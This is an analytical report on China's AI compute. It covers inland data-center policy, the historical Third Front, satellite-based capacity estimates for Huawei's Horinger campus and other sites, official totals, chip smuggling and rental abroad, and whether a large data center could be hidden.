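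A separate policy does link the interior to national security. In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a "strategic hinterland" and backups for key industries. The wording suggests that Chinese leaders want the country to keep functioning if war, blockade or disaster disrupts the coast. The data center rules from the same month don't use the phrase. One can infer that some officials see inland computing as part of the hinterland, but the program's published texts don't establish this.

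Energy supply explains the choice of sites better than protection from attack does. A government mainly worried about attack would be expected to move its most critical services, but the 2021 plan leaves financial trading and power-grid applications in the cities. It also concentrates large data centers in a few named areas, which state television openly films. One affiliated project in Xinjiang is 50 km from Kazakhstan, and Heilongjiang borders Russia. Both neighbors are friendly to China, so choosing these sites wasn't necessarily reckless, but distance from the border can't have been the reason.

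Backup is the best evidence that the program is partly meant to protect data in a war. Several state banks have invested in data centers at Horinger or in Guizhou, and an inland copy of their records would be useful after a war or a flood. Guizhou also has data centers in mountain caves, which state television praises for their natural coolness. The caves might offer some protection too, but ordinary disaster planning is enough to explain the backups, and low cooling bills are enough to explain the caves.

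Hanso, who writes for an Estonian defense think tank, also attributes the move inland to renewable energy and lower temperatures, and notes that the Chinese military could use the computing power. Military use would make the sites more important in a war, but it wouldn't show that the government put them inland to protect them.

### The Third Front

China has previously moved industry inland for fear of war. In 1964, Mao Zedong and other leaders worried that too many factories were in coastal and northeastern cities within reach of American bombers. The United States was escalating the war in Vietnam, and relations with the Soviet Union had broken down. The government responded with the Third Front, a campaign to build a second industrial base in the interior that could keep supplying the army if the coast fell.

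Planners told builders to choose sites near mountains, spread them out and hide them. Some workshops were built in caves. The state built steelworks, arms plants and railways, and moved whole factories with their workers from cities such as Shanghai. According to Chinese official figures, the campaign cost about 205 billion yuan between 1964 and 1980, roughly 40% of state spending on construction in those years, and sent some four million people inland.

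No invasion came, and many of the factories were expensive to run because parts and fuel had to travel over bad roads between scattered valleys. The economist Barry Naughton estimated in *The Third Front* (1988) that Chinese industrial output was 10% to 15% lower than it would have been without the campaign. From 1983, the government closed, merged or relocated many of the worst-placed plants. *Mao's Third Front* (2020), by the historian Covell Meyskens, focuses more on what remained, including railways and industrial towns in regions that previously had few of either.

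The two programs cover some of the same places. The usual definition of the Third Front region includes five of today's ten clusters (Tianfu, Chongqing, Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei), and its southern boundary runs near Shaoguan. Horinger, now one of the most popular places for data centers, was outside the area that Mao's planners considered safe. It is on the side of China that faced Mongolia, a Soviet ally.

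The methods have much less in common. Third Front planners accepted high costs for dispersal and secrecy, while today's planners seek low costs and encourage large, well-publicized clusters. The Third Front was meant to work without the coast, but the inland data centers depend on eastern customers and the fiber links to them. The financial burden is also far smaller. The 4 trillion yuan planned for 2026 to 2030 averages 800 billion a year, less than 2% of China's fixed-asset investment in 2024, and most of it should come from companies.

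The two programs are most alike in their risk of building in the wrong place. In both, local officials had reasons to start projects whether or not the location made economic sense, and poor connections to the east made the projects more expensive to use. But a badly placed data center is easier to correct than a steelworks in a remote valley, because its owner has to replace the chips every few years anyway and can put the next ones somewhere else.

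## Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia, followed from orbit

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a data center in Inner Mongolia's Horinger cluster. Epoch AI has followed the site's growth in satellite images, without the air permits and company filings that helped at Abilene. The images show fairly well which buildings are running and how much cooling they have, but the site's computing capacity is much less certain.

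### A site announced in advance

China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) reported a groundbreaking ceremony for the campus on October 8, 2023, and gave the site's area as 398 hectares (4 square kilometers). Foreign analysts therefore knew the owner, the district and the rough size before any building stood there, and did not have to search for the site.

The article also mentioned a planned capacity of more than a million servers, but that figure is little help in estimating AI compute because it doesn't separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Land area is no better a guide, since Stargate Abilene covers slightly less ground but has nearly five times Horinger's IT power.

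The campus, which replaced villages, has West, South and North zones. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes nearly identical three-story buildings in all three zones, but their roofs differ. In an image from August 2026, one building in the North zone has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, while its neighbor has no visible cooling equipment. Roofs in the South zone hold many more cooling units.

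AI servers need a lot of cooling, so Epoch AI concluded that the North zone probably does other work and left it out of the estimates. The equipment there had not changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that the buildings were waiting for a delivery. An estimate based on the number of buildings or their floor space would have overstated the campus's AI computing.

### When the buildings started running

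The table follows the history in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Power and computing capacity are running totals.

| Date | Event | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins in all three zones | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 (West) running | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 (South) running | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 (South) running | 170 | 81,000 |
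| December 2026 (forecast) | Building 2 (West) running | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | Building 6 (South) running | 351 | 141,000 |

Building 1 took 20 months from land clearing to operation, compared with about 16 for the first buildings at Abilene and New Carlisle. It looked structurally complete on February 24, 2025. The first sign that it was running was colored traces on some of its cooling fans in an image from June 11. These traces show only that the fans were spinning at that moment, which could also happen during a test of the cooling system before the servers arrived.

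Water vapor is better evidence of heat. On March 5, 2026, a white cloud seemed to hang over some of Building 1's cooling towers. Building 4 had its towers by then, but they showed no vapor, and a crane still stood over the building. The weather was the same for both, so the difference suggests that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity. Vapor is harder to see in warm weather, so its absence in July would have been much weaker evidence.

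By May 12, some of Building 4's fans were turning and cars stood between the building and its backup generators. On August 18, Building 5's fans were turning.

Snow can also help show which chillers are running. According to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), some chillers at Alibaba's campus northwest of Beijing had snow in their fan openings in late December 2025. Those chillers were probably off, because warm air would have melted the snow, and the ones without snow were probably on. Epoch AI still expected the buildings with snow-covered chillers to be in full use by January 3, 2026. Those buildings account for about half of the site's estimated power, and Epoch AI has no later high-resolution image to confirm the date.

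The dates at Horinger are approximate because Epoch AI had only seven high-resolution images of the campus, with a gap of almost nine months between June 2025 and March 2026. Building 4 could have reached full operation at any time between March 5 and May 12, and Building 1 could have started up to three and a half months before the June image. Dating a building's opening to the week would require many more images.

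### Local notices and half-seen buildings

Building 2 looked structurally complete on June 7, 2026, though construction equipment still surrounded it. It passed "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, according to a local government announcement. Epoch AI took this as the end of construction and added three months for installing the servers, which gives an estimated opening date of December 22. The building could open earlier, because there was already very little construction activity there on August 18. The announcement also shows that Chinese officials publish some of the kinds of paperwork that analysts rely on in the United States.

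The forecast for Building 6 is much rougher. Building 6 was the only new building under construction in August 2026, and work on Building 3 had not begun. Epoch AI averaged two construction times to get the February 2028 date: about two years from the start of the shell to full operation at Horinger, and an estimated 550 days for a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus. A reported second phase could bring the campus at Horinger to 50 buildings, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm it and doesn't include it in the forecast.

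### How full the racks are

Cottier and Bye estimate from the cooling equipment that Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5 could support 286 MW of IT power. The Epoch AI database lists 216 MW for the same buildings because Epoch AI multiplies capacity by the share of racks that hold equipment in the Horinger New Area, the surrounding development zone. That share is reportedly about 76%.

286 MW × 0.76 = 217 MW

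By the same reasoning, the three buildings running in August had enough cooling for about 224 MW. The listed 170 MW is an estimate of how much of that capacity had servers installed.

This is one of the weakest steps in the estimate, because the 76% is an average for a whole district and Huawei's own buildings could be much fuller or emptier. If every rack were full, the August figure would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100e. At 40% occupancy, close to the rate reported for three other inland clusters in 2025, it would fall to about 43,000.

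### Which chips are inside

Huawei makes its own Ascend chips and owns the chips at Horinger, so an analyst can be fairly confident that they are Ascends. Company documents describe "hypernode" servers at the campus, which Huawei designed mainly for training and running large models. The exact Ascend chip is harder to determine. As at other sites, Epoch AI inferred it from chip sales, using Huawei's sales from about four months before each building opened.

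The three running buildings hold an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing capacity of an H100, so the chips total 81,000 H100e. Cottier and Bye give a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

They also checked whether Huawei could have supplied that many chips. They estimate that it had sold 907,000 units of the 910C by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have received about 12% of them. That share is plausible for a flagship site, but it doesn't show that the chips went there. Huawei could equally have sold more of them to other companies and left some racks empty.

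### Why 7% became 5.5%

Epoch AI's November report says that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. This ratio uses the figure of 1.112 million H100e that Epoch AI had published for Colossus 2 in August:

81,000 / 1,112,000 = 7.3%

By November 30, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100e, which puts Horinger at 5.5% of Colossus 2's capacity. The 7% was correct for the data behind it but went out of date within weeks. If Building 2 opens in December, Horinger would have 104,000 H100e, which would again be 7% of the current figure for Colossus 2.

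The uncertainty about Horinger is larger than either change. Across the 90% interval, it would have between 2.4% and 9.6% of Colossus 2's present capacity, but it has 14% of Colossus 2's IT power. A rival that compared the two sites by electricity alone would therefore put Horinger's relative importance at about two and a half times what the chip estimates suggest.

### Computing capacity per megawatt

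Dividing H100e by IT power shows how much computing each site gets from its electricity. Adding two other Chinese sites makes the comparison more useful. Alibaba's Zhangbei campus has almost exactly the same IT power as Horinger, and the data center company VNET owns a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the possible owner and user of the chips there, but marks this as speculative.

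| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 (assumed) | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C, some 910B (assumed) | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| VNET Ulanqab | Ascend 910C (assumed) | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |

Most of the spread comes from the chips. A B200 or B300 has about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100. Dividing Colossus 2's total IT power by its number of chips gives roughly 2.1 kilowatts per chip, compared with 1.5 kilowatts at Horinger. Each Nvidia chip uses about 40% more power than a 910C but does more than three times as many calculations. US export controls keep Huawei from using the most advanced manufacturing, which produces smaller transistors that generally need less energy per calculation.

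The H20 at the bottom of the table is slow because Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. It has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is faster. The figure of 32,000 H100e therefore probably understates how well Zhangbei can run trained models.

Small differences in the last column mean little. Horinger and Ulanqab supposedly use the same main chip, yet Ulanqab gets 17% more H100e per megawatt. The few older chips at Horinger explain only part of the gap. Epoch AI also seems to have assumed about 1.4 kilowatts per chip at Ulanqab, slightly less than at Horinger.

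The estimated cost doesn't help identify the chips either, because Epoch AI calculates it from IT power, at $38 billion per gigawatt, whatever the hardware. Sites with the same power get the same estimate, as Zhangbei and Horinger do at $6.4 billion.

### How wrong an observer could be

An analyst who counted the cooling units on Horinger's three running buildings and got 224 MW, but knew nothing about the owner or the racks, could reach estimates of computing capacity that differ by a factor of about six. If the analyst assumed full racks and chips like those at Colossus 2, the estimate would be about 265,000 H100e, more than three times Epoch AI's. With H20 chips, it would be about 42,000 H100e, half of Epoch AI's.

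The chip type matters most where the owner is uncertain. At Horinger, an analyst can rule out the high estimate with some confidence because Huawei has strong reasons to use its own chips. At Ulanqab, Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips, and it inferred that each building was running three months after it looked complete. The campus would have about 42,000 H100e with H20 chips and about 260,000 with the chips used at Colossus 2. The estimate of 123,000 is a reasonable middle value, but the images alone can't exclude either of the others. Cottier and Bye put Ulanqab among the few Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but correcting the chip type alone could change that ranking.

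Growth in power can also overstate growth in computing capacity. Horinger's IT power should double between August 2026 and early 2028, but Epoch AI expects its computing capacity to grow by only 74%. The difference is due to Building 6, which would add 135 MW and 37,000 H100e. That is about 270 H100e per megawatt, a little over half the rate of the other buildings.

The reason is that the building will reportedly use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, which are slower than the 910C on the 8-bit calculations that H100e measures. Epoch AI's report on Huawei's chip plans puts the 950 at roughly half an H100. Huawei gave it much less silicon for calculation than the 910C, probably because Chinese factories can make smaller pieces with fewer defects. Epoch AI assumes room for 100,000 of the new chips and applies the same 76% occupancy:

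100,000 × 0.76 × 0.5 = 38,000 H100e

The 950 compares better on 4-bit calculations, which it does twice as fast and which companies can use for inference. Huawei also plans a successor with twice the performance, which may be available by 2028. If the same number of those chips went into Building 6, the building would add about 76,000 H100e, and this would not require any change visible by satellite.

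At Google's Omaha campus, tracking cooling equipment would instead underestimate the growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI projects that the campus will grow from 199,000 H100e on 237 MW to 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in 2028, which would raise computing capacity per megawatt from about 840 to 2,290 H100e. Someone who tracked both campuses only by their cooling equipment would wrongly expect Horinger's computing capacity to grow faster than Omaha's.

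## Counting China's AI compute: what open sources locate and what they miss

Epoch AI estimates that the campuses at Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei together have about 236,000 H100e. Official Chinese statistics imply a national total roughly ten times as large. Most of the country's AI compute is therefore in buildings that open sources haven't identified. Chinese companies also depend on some compute outside China.

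### What the official totals count

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) publishes a total for "intelligent computing", meaning machines optimized for AI. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* distinguishes this category from supercomputing. The total measures capacity, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one.

Tao gives the total for June 2025 as 788 EFLOPS, counted in 16-bit calculations. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports the total for the end of March 2026, which a vice minister announced on April 21. According to *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*, the ministry's total for June 2026 was 2,185 EFLOPS, up 177% in a year. Dividing 2,185 by 2.77 gives 789, which is close to Tao's figure, so the later totals almost certainly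 belong to the same series and also count 16-bit calculations.

An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, according to the chip tables of Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The March figure then converts as follows:

1,882 × 10<sup>18</sup> / (989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 1.9 million H100e

H100e normally refers to 8-bit calculations, but the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit makes little difference here. Most of these chips do 8-bit calculations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so their speed relative to the H100 is about the same either way.

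| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | 2.5 million |

The December figure comes from the National Data Administration, via CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The July figure comes from *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*.

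The conversion assumes that operators report ordinary peak speeds. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip many of the zeros. If every operator reported those higher speeds, the true totals would be half as large. Comparing peak speeds also somewhat overstates the performance of Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 76% of the H100's peak speed, but Blablová and Rahman cite tests by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance.

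The growth in the table is too uneven to reflect new machines alone. The total rose by 265 EFLOPS in July 2026, almost as much as in the three months before. Some sites probably reported late, or the two agencies count slightly different things. The market research firm IDC, which Tao cites, had forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, a third less than the official figure. China may have built faster than IDC expected, but IDC may also count fewer machines.

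Another official series gives much smaller numbers. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) puts China's total computing power at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, with 90 EFLOPS for AI. AI capacity can't have grown from 90 to 788 EFLOPS in six months. The 90 most likely counts 32-bit calculations, because Hanso notes that the national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025 was in that unit. Such a figure is almost useless for estimating H100e, because an H100 does 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit calculations a second but 494 trillion in a simplified format for AI. The 90 EFLOPS could therefore mean 1.3 million H100e or 180,000.

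Comparing figures in different units can also make China's compute look secret. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the 1,882 EFLOPS with China's entries in the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, and reported that some experts suspected a "dark pool" of compute. But the Top500 tests machines on 64-bit calculations, which an H100 does about 15 times more slowly than 16-bit ones. Entry is also voluntary, and few companies enter their AI clusters. The factor of 6,000 shows how little of China's compute is in the Top500, but it is a poor guide to how much the government has hidden.

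### Checking the totals against chip supply

A better check is to count the chips that China has made, imported and smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e through domestic production and legal imports by the end of 2025. The median estimate for smuggled chips adds 660,000 H100e, for a total of nearly 1.9 million. Across the 90% confidence interval for smuggling, the total ranges from 1.5 to 2.8 million.

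The official figure for the same date, 1.6 million, is within that range, which is fairly good evidence that the official series is about the right size and that 16-bit is the right unit. The match can't show whether officials count smuggled chips. Selling them isn't illegal in China, so an operator has no obvious legal reason to leave them out, but it might still want to protect a supplier.

Huawei's chips could account for about half of the total. Cottier and Bye estimate that by March 2026 Huawei had sold 600,000 of the older 910B in addition to its 907,000 910Cs. At 0.38 H100e per 910B and 0.76 per 910C, these come to about 920,000 H100e. But estimates of Huawei's output differ considerably. For 2024, Blablová and Rahman cite a report of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, while SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives 507,000 Ascends of all kinds.

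ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China's AI workloads need about 2.8 million H100e, close to the 2.7 million that another ChinaTalk analyst, Aqib Zakaria, had found by counting supply. The two analysts didn't share their numbers beforehand, but the demand estimate involved a lot of guessing, as its author admits. Both totals are larger than the official ones, partly because Zakaria included Western cloud computing that Chinese companies use.

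### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty in the supply count. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways, from chips that went missing on the way to their buyers and from the number and size of dealers in China. The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100e and the second 700,000, but each has an upper limit more than three times its median.

The biggest reported cases show why the range is so wide. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest at least half of the total did. In another case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, in storage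 or somewhere else.

Epoch AI estimates that journalists and investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of smuggling. Reported cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100e, so any estimate of the total depends more on the assumed detection rate than on any single case.

Trade records provide some independent evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but the two customs offices may also classify or value some goods differently. Even complete trade records wouldn't show which buildings the chips went to.

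### How little of it is on the map

Globaia (2026) copied the Epoch AI database on September 4, when it listed 86 sites, three of them in China. By the end of November the database covered 99 sites, at least four of them in China: Horinger, Ulanqab, Zhangbei and Huawei's campus at Wuhu, in Anhui province. China has about 4% of the sites in the database but about 10% of the world's AI compute.

Wuhu probably matches or slightly exceeds Horinger, according to Cottier and Bye. If its capacity is between Horinger's 81,000 H100e and Ulanqab's 123,000, the four sites together have between 317,000 and 359,000, or 13% to 14% of the official total for July 2026. Worldwide, the database covers about 46% of AI compute.

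The missing compute is unlikely to be in a few giant campuses. Cottier and Bye searched for AI data centers across China's major hubs and examined several of the largest candidates in depth. Only Ulanqab and Wuhu seemed likely to match Horinger in size. The remaining 2.1 million H100e would fill about 26 sites as large as Horinger. If the search missed nothing larger, that compute must be spread over more than 26 sites, and probably many more.

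According to official statistics, over 85% of the compute in July 2026 was in the eight hubs of the Eastern Data, Western Computing program and three areas for coordinating computing with power supply. But the hubs are large regions, some of them around the biggest eastern cities, so this barely narrows the search.

### Plans from unnamed sources

Some of the largest Chinese sites in the news don't exist yet, including the best known, DeepSeek's. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of roughly one gigawatt at Ulanqab that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. TechNode later reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at its Inner Mongolia data center. Both articles relay Bloomberg, which relied on people familiar with the project, so they don't confirm each other. DeepSeek hadn't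 acknowledged the site when The Next Web's article came out.

The 160,000 chips on order would need less than 300 MW, well short of one gigawatt, because Epoch AI's figures for the next building at Horinger imply about 1.8 kilowatts of IT power per chip. DeepSeek would have to buy several times as many chips to fill the site. At about half an H100 each, the chips on order come to 80,000 H100e, almost exactly what Horinger has now.

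Huawei may not be able to supply them soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-speed memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese cloud companies have also ordered hundreds of thousands of Ascend 950s, and DeepSeek is reportedly developing its own chip. The shortage, the competing orders or DeepSeek's chip could each change the schedule or the type of chip used.

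The Beijing developer Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) also plans roughly 1 GW of capacity with Chinese chips, according to reports citing unnamed sources. If both companies filled a gigawatt of IT power with Huawei's chips, they would have between 540,000 and 960,000 H100e, or between a fifth and two-fifths of the present national total. The figure depends on whether the chips were more like those planned for Horinger or those already there. Counting the plans as existing capacity would substantially overstate China's compute, and Inner Mongolia's in particular.

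### Tenders for restricted chips

Tenders and local approvals look like firmer evidence because they are official documents. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, again based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes 39 planned sites, mostly in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. Local authorities had approved the sites, although the United States doesn't allow exports to China of the H100 and H200 chips planned for them.

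These plans come to about 115,000 H100e, nearly half as much as Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei combined. The builders would have had to get the chips from smugglers. Epoch AI's median estimates are 159,000 H100e smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, so enough chips may have entered the country, but the builders of the 39 sites would have needed a large share of them, in competition with other buyers. A tender doesn't show that the chips were delivered, and its issuer may only have wanted to convince officials that it was seeking them.

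In November 2025, Tao reported that data centers with government support had to use only Chinese chips, and that projects under construction had to replace foreign ones. Some of the 39 sites may therefore have opened with Ascends, or not opened at all. Satellite images would do little to show which chips a finished site has.

Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, an older dataset, handles this problem by recording separate judgments of whether each cluster is planned, running or out of use, and of how likely it is to exist in roughly the form the sources describe. National totals made by adding up announcements usually leave out both judgments.

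### Unclear tenants

The buildings at Ulanqab exist, but it isn't clear who uses them, and ByteDance's role there is still a guess. VNET has described its campus there as geared to large language models and able to handle training. In its October 2026 entry, Epoch AI projects that the campus will grow from 123,000 to 388,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2027, which would make it almost five times as large as Horinger is now.

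Whether ByteDance is the tenant determines whether analysts have located a large part of its computing or none of it among the four sites. If it isn't the tenant, some other company has far more compute than they realize. DeepSeek's planned data center is also supposed to be in Ulanqab, so analysts could easily draw the wrong conclusion about either company from a new building site there.

### Small halls and converted buildings

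Searching for large new campuses misses chips in ordinary buildings. *Diversion and resale* cites a Chinese dealer whose customers ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. Three hundred H100s need about 0.4 MW of IT power, well below the size at which an automated classifier recognized data centers from above. They could fit in a few spare rows of an existing data center without new rooftop cooling.

Many such sites could together hold a lot of compute. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) counts 284 data centers in the eastern province at the end of 2025, with a combined 65.5 EFLOPS of AI computing. If that is a 16-bit figure, it equals about 66,000 H100e, less than the three buildings at Horinger in Inner Mongolia hold. An analyst would have to check hundreds of buildings in Jiangsu to find it all.

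Larger conversions are easier to see but also easy to misread. In July 2026, Epoch AI dated the start of work at Alibaba's Zhangbei campus to May 2024, based on groundwork around the buildings. By September it had revised the date to July 2024, when new chillers began to appear on the first three buildings. In a conversion, the usual signs of construction, such as cleared land and a rising frame, may be years older than the AI equipment.

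Empty racks cause the opposite error, an overestimate. At Ulanqab, the newest building to open accounts for 29,000 H100e, almost a quarter of the site's total, but Epoch AI inferred the opening from the finished exterior alone. If the owner had trouble getting chips, much of that capacity may have arrived later or still be missing. The official totals should be less prone to this error because they are supposed to count machines, not buildings.

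### Compute rented in Malaysia and elsewhere

These difficulties all concern chips inside China, but Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, mainly in Malaysia, and use them over the internet. US export controls generally allowed this until November 2026.

Nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent from the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025. It subtracts sales to China, chips that cloud companies don't rent out and chips set aside for the leading American labs, which leaves about 9 million H100e available to rent. That is an upper limit on what Chinese companies rent, since companies in every other country rent chips too. The low estimate is 670,000 H100e, about the same as the median estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Including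 that amount would raise the official total for July 2026 by more than a quarter.

DayOne Nusajaya, in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, ranked fifth in the world by IT power in an earlier 2026 version of Epoch AI's database. Its 473 MW is more than Horinger and Ulanqab have combined, but its size doesn't show how much of it Chinese companies use.

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may then have bought advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licenses. On May 31, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) clarified that exporters need a license to supply such chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. Data centers operating in good faith could keep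 running.

Under that guidance, Chinese companies could still rent chips that others owned. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 also restricts such rentals. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Its effect will depend on how many licenses the government grants and whether the government can identify a data center's customers, since a Chinese company could rent through an intermediary.

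Early reports suggest that access to chips abroad matters a great deal. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all that access. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, estimates that Chinese models could lag their competitors by up to nine months. That estimate covers the combined effect of the rental rule, tighter limits on chip sales, and a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival model's outputs.

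"Chinese compute" can therefore mean the chips in China, the chips that Chinese companies own or the chips that they use. The last two can include chips abroad. Pilz and colleagues note that many AI supercomputers are available remotely, so their location doesn't determine who uses them. A lab in Beijing may train a model on chips in Johor, Malaysia, which neither a map of Chinese data centers nor the ministry's statistics would include. A foreign government that wanted to interrupt the work might have to deal with Malaysia, but the United States could also try to do it with a licensing decision.

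If the November rule works, more of this computing will probably move to China, where it could be easier to locate. MIIT's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for clusters of 100,000 or more AI chips, and campuses of that size are much harder to overlook than a few racks in Jiangsu. The move would take years, though, because Huawei can't quickly replace the Nvidia chips that the labs would lose.

### Where the leading labs train

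Even a complete map of China's data centers wouldn't show where its labs train their models. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman. DeepSeek also intends to use its 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips for inference and currently has no plans to train on them. The most visible Huawei campuses may therefore run inference while the labs train on Nvidia clusters that are smaller, older or abroad.

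The labs' own publications seldom help. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. Among notable labs, only Zhipu had documented training on Ascend chips. Some labs publicize their hardware but not its location. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If those chips were 910Cs, the cluster would have about 38,000 H100e, more than Zhangbei. Yet none of the four Chinese sites named in the Epoch AI database is known to be Meituan's.

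| Developer | Known well | Known roughly | Hardly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | It owns the AI campus at Horinger | Computing capacity there, within a factor of about two | Which models it trains there |
| Alibaba | It owns the Zhangbei campus | Power and probable chip type | How much of its training happens there or abroad |
| ByteDance | No training site | Possible use of Ulanqab; preference for Nvidia chips in training | Where those Nvidia chips are |
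| DeepSeek | It trained earlier models on Nvidia chips | Plan for a large site at Ulanqab, at least partly for inference | Where it trains now |
| Z.AI | It has trained on Huawei chips | Plan for about 1 GW with Chinese chips | Which sites it uses |
| Moonshot | No training site | Heavy dependence on chips abroad | Which countries and buildings |
| Meituan | No training site | Claimed cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips | Where the cluster is |

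## Whether a large AI data center could be hidden

In the summer of 2021, outside researchers using commercial satellite images found two unannounced fields of missile silos that China was building in its western deserts. One team reported a field near Yumen, in Gansu, at the end of June. About a month later, the Federation of American Scientists reported more than 100 suspected silos near Hami, in Xinjiang. US Strategic Command then all but confirmed the second find on Twitter, the political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg wrote on the website Good Authority.

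The silos were easy to recognize once someone looked in the right place, because few civilian projects look like them. They stood about three kilometers apart in a regular grid on open desert, and the builders had covered many of the holes with dome-shaped shelters, a type researchers already knew from a Chinese missile training area.

China may not have tried very hard to hide its missile silos, so their discovery is weaker evidence of what a determined state could hide. Some analysts suspected that China wanted the silos seen, so that rivals would have to guess which ones held missiles.

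A data center is harder to recognize than a silo field because it looks like other large buildings. But it constantly uses far more electricity than a finished silo and has to get rid of the heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the demand of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 MW. A site of that capacity would have slightly less compute than the Ulanqab campus and 7% as much as Colossus 2.

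Each year, new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before, so in three years the same capacity would need only about 32 MW. This makes a fixed amount of compute easier to hide over time, but a site that keeps pace with the largest one becomes harder to hide, because the largest site's power more than doubles every year.

### Underground halls

Several companies already run data centers underground. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof has one of about 1,200 square meters, called Pionen, in a former civil defense shelter in Stockholm. Tencent has more than 30,000 square meters of tunnels in a hillside in Gui'an, one of China's ten official data center clusters. The operator of Lefdal Mine, a former mineral mine in Norway, advertises room for about 120,000 square meters of data halls and over 200 MW, but much of that capacity has not been installed.

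None of the three is secret, but they show that putting tens of megawatts underground is practical and that 100 to 200 MW probably is too. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that AI data centers are too large and hot to bury is more convincing for gigawatt campuses, which nobody has yet put underground. The UAE plans to build underground at Stargate UAE because of the danger of attack, and the site's location is public.

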